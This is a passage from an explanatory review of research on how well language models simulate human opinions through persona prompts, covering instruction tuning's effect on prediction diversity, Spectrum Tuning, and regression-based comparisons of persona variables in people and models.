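The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the real split. If people divide 70–30 and a model predicts 60–40, its error is 0.1. An equal guess of 50–50 has an error of 0.2, so the model scores 50. To avoid dividing by zero, the benchmark uses the average error of the equal guess across a dataset. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than the equal guess.

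Hu and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions of 13 pretrained models. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant and usually includes SFT and preference training. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.94 between disagreement and improvement. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a question with two answers. The pretrained models did better on more divided questions.

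Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and lowered them by 1.74 points by concentrating the models' predictions on fewer answers. Tuning therefore helped on average, and they attribute the loss to the two kinds of training having different targets. Let p be the distribution of human text, q the model's distribution and σ the distribution that preference training aims for.

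- Pretraining minimises the sum of p × log(p/q), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write.
- Preference training minimises the sum of q × log(q/σ). An answer the model never gives has q = 0 and adds nothing to this sum, so the model can drop a perfectly good answer at little cost.

The experiment fits this explanation, but Hu and colleagues measured the two types of model differently. They read the pretrained models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, and asked the tuned models to write out percentages. Although they chose the method that suited each type best, the comparison still mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the question was asked.

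The five best models also did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse when the prompt named a specific group. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points), followed by political groups (5.0), and smallest for gender (1.2). These are probably high estimates, because the team picked questions on which groups differ most.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested in-context steerability, which is a model's ability to adapt to evidence about a particular person or task. They gave models a description and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons across three model families and raised it in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.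 On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the tuned models had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts again from the pretrained model. Each training sequence has a description followed by many examples in random order, often from one person, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. The description alone doesn't determine the first output, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all plausible outputs. It can then narrow the range as it sees more examples.

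On datasets kept out of training, Spectrum Tuning matched the pretrained model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. It differs most clearly from ordinary instruction tuning in the probabilities the model gives to answers. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the three versions of Gemma had similar accuracy, between 40% and 43%, but the instruction-tuned version was far more confident when it was wrong. It typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 2%, against 22% for the pretrained version and 26% after Spectrum Tuning. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's loss figures.)

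Spectrum Tuning also increased variety. Given only a description of a task with many correct answers, the models produced 37 different valid answers per 100 attempts after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 12 after ordinary instruction tuning and 6 with no tuning. But the Spectrum-tuned models did worse on general tests than their instruction-tuned counterparts and often failed to meet requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues did not test personas with clashing traits, so the method's effect on the congruity gap is unknown.

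A developer can also strengthen a persona without retraining. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed the model's scores for each next word under both the persona prompt and a standard assistant prompt, then amplified the difference. With one persona statement, this raised the steerability of Qwen 2.5 7B on Miehling's benchmark from 0.60 to 0.73. The method required about twice the computation and did some damage to the model's other abilities at high settings.

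## How much personal characteristics explain, in people and in models

Hu and Collier first measured how well persona variables predict people's answers, then tested whether adding these variables to a prompt improves a model's predictions.

### Separating the readers from the texts

Some of the variation in toxicity ratings comes from the texts, since almost everyone rates a threat as more toxic than a remark about the weather. Hu and Collier separated this from the differences between readers with a mixed-effects regression:

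rating = overall average + effect of the rater's persona variables + effect of the text + remainder

The effect of the text is a random intercept, which is a separate baseline for each text that raises or lowers everyone's rating of it by the same amount. The regression gives two versions of R²:

- Marginal R² is the share of all the variation that the persona variables account for by themselves.
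- Conditional R² is the share that the persona variables and the texts account for together.

For the toxicity ratings that Sap and colleagues collected, marginal R² is 0.045 and conditional R² is 0.611. The persona variables therefore account for 4.5% of the variation and the texts for 56.6% (0.611 − 0.045). The other 38.9% comes from everything else, including traits that nobody recorded, passing moods and careless clicks. Seven of the ten datasets split as follows, with the 2012 presidential vote for comparison:

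| What people judged | Persona variables | Texts | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability, paid raters | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Social bias | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
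| Presidential vote | 71.9% | none | 28.1% |

Across all ten datasets, the persona variables account for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 1.4%, overlooking the lowest figure in its own table.)

Comparing the rating tasks with the vote is slightly unfair, because every voter answered the same question, so no variation could come from the texts. Excluding the variation between texts raises the persona variables' share in the rating tasks to between 1% and 15%, still far below the vote's 72%.

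Hu and Collier attribute the high figure for voting to political polarisation, which has made votes easier to predict. The number of facts recorded about each person can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues also recorded attitudes and habits, and no single variable in their data adds more than 2.4 percentage points to what the others explain. The 72% for American voters isn't fixed either, since Hu and Collier give 50% for the vote in a later check, without explaining the difference.

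### Adding the persona to the prompt

Next, Hu and Collier gave language models the same facts. They drew 600 ratings from each of four datasets and asked six large models to predict each one, once with the rater's persona in the prompt and once without. The average changes were small, and they depend on the measure:

| Task | Average change in R² | Average change in error | GPT-4's R², without and with persona |
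|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | +0.03 | −0.14 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.16, 0.12 |
| Politeness | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Irony | +0.01 | not used | 0.03, 0.05 |

Error means the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, in points on a five-point scale. The first figure in the table is recalculated from the six models' scores, because the 0.06 printed in the paper doesn't match them. Nearly all of that gain came from the untuned Llama 2 70B, whose R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but the persona made it slightly worse on three of the four tasks.

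On Kumar and colleagues' data, the error fell by a fifth of a point, but R² didn't improve. R² in this test reflects only whether the model's ratings rise and fall with the human ones. If a model rates everything one point too high and the persona lowers all its ratings by a point, the error shrinks but the model is no better at telling one reader from another. Much of the drop in error probably came from this kind of shift.

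Hu and Collier also examined which texts benefit most from personas, sorting them by how often raters disagreed (entropy) and how far apart their ratings were (standard deviation). Personas reduced the error most when disagreement was frequent but mild, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less when raters mostly agreed, since a model can predict those ratings without knowing who is reading. They also helped less when ratings ran from 0 to 4, which Hu and Collier suggest is because a persona can nudge a prediction from 3 to 4 but rarely moves it from 0 to 4. The test used error rather than R², so a general shift in level could again account for some of the benefit.

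### The election survey and the 81% figure

Hu and Collier ran a further test on the 2012 election survey to keep differences between texts out of the results. They took 600 respondents and 21 questions, on subjects from prayer to the president's handling of the economy, and paired each question with two levels of persona detail, which gave 42 combinations. For each combination, they compared the share of the variation in people's answers explained by a linear regression on the persona variables with the share explained by the model's predictions.

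The models did better as the persona variables explained more of the variation in people's answers, but no model beat the regression. One of the best, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 trained with DPO, captured 81% of what the regression explained. On combinations where the regression explained less than 10%, the models often explained nothing. Nine of the ten rating datasets are below that level, which led Hu and Collier to conclude that persona prompting can't reliably simulate different perspectives on such tasks.

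The 81% is a share of the variance that the regression explains, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of the variance in human responses. For example, the regression explains 40% of the variation in how often people pray, so a model that captures 81% of this explains about 32% of the total. The figure summarizes 42 combinations, probably as the slope of a line through them, so it won't hold exactly for each question.

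Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline because it only adds up separate effects. It can't represent an interaction, such as parenthood making a difference only among religious people. If interactions matter, the persona variables contain more information than the regression finds, and the models fall further short of what is possible than a comparison with the regression shows.

Another flaw works in the opposite direction. A regression with many variables partly fits chance patterns in a small sample, and Hu and Collier don't describe testing theirs on people left out of the fit. The persona variables explain 10.6% of the variation in the full data from Kumar and colleagues but 20% in the sample of 600, and overfitting is the most likely reason for the increase. Some of the variation the regression explained in the election survey, particularly where it explained under 10%, may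 also have been chance, which no model could have predicted.

### A persona moves a model more than it separates people

The figure of under 10% is for human raters and doesn't imply that personas have little effect on models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' scores, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1%. A high figure was expected because those personas were designed to differ in intensity. A fair comparison needs the same personas and the same questions for people and models.

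Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, made that comparison using data from the European Social Survey. They sampled 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona from 31 of each person's answers: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Suchecki and Florès used regression to predict both the human and the synthetic answers from the 31 persona details, always testing it on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

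The models' answers vary less overall than people's, which could distort a comparison of ordinary R² values. The study therefore expresses everything as a percentage of the variation in the human answers:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variation | 100 | 87.2 | 61.5 |
| Variation the persona accounts for | 19.2 | 61.7 | 46.8 |
| Remaining variation | 80.8 | 25.5 | 14.7 |

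Personal characteristics influence the models' answers two to three times as much as they influence people's. Yet the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the matched person. A regression trained on other respondents and given the same characteristics reached 0.44.

A persona can strongly influence a model's answers and still be a poor guide to how people answer. Suppose 60% of people who value tradition agree with a statement, compared with 40% of an equally large group who don't. Valuing tradition then explains only 4% of the variation in their answers. If a model has every traditional persona agree and every other persona disagree, valuing tradition explains 100% of the variation in the model's answers, but the model still predicts the wrong answer for 40% of people.

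Besides exaggerating, the models weigh the facts in a persona differently from how those facts matter in people. They rely heavily on whichever value sounds most like the question. On personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. In people it accounted for 25%, less than the country they lived in. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced more variation in each model's answers than the human answers contained in total.

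Noise in human answers makes people look less predictable than they are. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that, for a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers to explain why they are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. Asking the model repeatedly didn't reproduce the differences between individuals either, since the variation between answers from the same persona was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the persona leaves unexplained.

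The design may have inflated the role of values, because the prompt always listed them last, right before the question. The prompt also told the model to play a "consumer", which is an odd role for questions about politics and religion. Both models are small and date from 2025, although Bang and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in newer models in their work on party labels. Florès founded FlashInsight, a company that offers synthetic samples. The central result does little to promote such samples, but the paper recommends synthetic respondents for early exploration and for testing questionnaires.

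In the European data, a regression without interactions explained 92% as much of the variation in people's answers as one that included them. If Hu and Collier's data are similar, their simple regression missed little by leaving interactions out.

### Would a richer persona help?

Hu and Collier suggest that better-chosen variables could make people more predictable. But if the unexplained variation is mostly noise, better variables will help only a little.

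Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question to find how far each person differed from it. Of the variation in these differences, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than due to a general habit, such as rating everything highly. Much about individuals therefore remains to be predicted even when the average answers are known.

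Longer personas captured little of it. In a second dataset drawn from the same pool of participants, Ahn and colleagues compared three versions of the prompt for GPT-4.1. With no facts about the person, the model explained 0.10% of the variation in people's differences from the average. Demographics raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers, psychological measures and cognitive tests raised it to 4.44%. A regression on the same records explained 9.00%, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. The model evidently did not use all the information in the records. Even the regression fell far short of 61%, so the records themselves probably lacked much of the relevant information.

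The best-known evidence for richer personas comes from interviews. Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people using their self-reports, including two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. They also did better than versions built from demographics alone, so the extra information helped. But the 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gives everyone the typical answer can also score well on average accuracy. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, giving everyone the average human answer was more accurate than using the language model.

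Fine-tuning on human answers made GPT-4.1's predictions more varied but no more accurate about individuals. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of human answers, but the model captured less than half as much as before of what was distinctive about each person's answers to particular questions. A synthetic population can therefore look realistically diverse even when most of its opinions are assigned to the wrong people.

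### Does the wording of the persona matter?

A better prompt might also improve predictions from the same facts. Hu and Collier tried five orderings and five paraphrases of their personas with four models, and reported minimal differences. That is accurate for toxicity, where R² varied by no more than 0.04 within a model, but it understates the differences for the vote, where Llama 2-Chat's R² ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 depending on the version of the persona.

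These versions all kept the same basic format. Lutz, Sen and colleagues varied that format in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). Their prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked it to think of such a person, or presented the facts as interview questions and answers. The prompts conveyed race and gender either through explicit labels or through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". In five open models, interviews and names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions than direct address and explicit labels.

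The effect on survey answers was smaller. With explicit labels, the interview format reduced the average distance between the best model's answers and a group's real distribution of opinions from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would score 0.25, and two of the largest models did worse than that. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, put over 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases.

Lutz and colleagues scored groups rather than individuals, so their results don't contradict Hu and Collier's. The results do mean that testing synonyms and word order isn't enough to show that a persona prompt is robust. Hu and Collier used the direct format with labelled facts, which was among the weaker choices Lutz and colleagues tested.

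### When personas improve the overall picture

Many users only want to know how a population's opinions divide. Fröhling and colleagues tested whether personas help more on questions that divide people more. They picked the ten questions with the least varied answers and the ten with the most varied answers from each of two American and two German surveys. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered as each respondent, using a persona made of five facts. The models also answered the same number of times without a persona, for comparison.

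Personas brought the models' answers closer to the real distribution on divisive questions, but moved them further from it on questions where most people agree. This pattern was stronger in the American surveys than in the German ones, and it partly reversed in the German General Social Survey.

A model given the same prompt thousands of times tends to repeat the same answer, which does little harm when most people agree but a lot when they are split. Any set of varied prompts would spread the answers out. Fröhling and colleagues also scored only the overall distribution of answers, so their result is compatible with the weak individual predictions found by both Ahn and colleagues and Suchecki and Florès.

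The content of the personas still made a difference. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the five facts, and the best was to take those that correlated most strongly with the target question in the survey data. This beat asking the language model which facts would be most useful. The result fits Hu and Collier's finding that models do better when the persona variables predict people's answers. But calculating those correlations requires real people's answers to the same question, or a very similar one.
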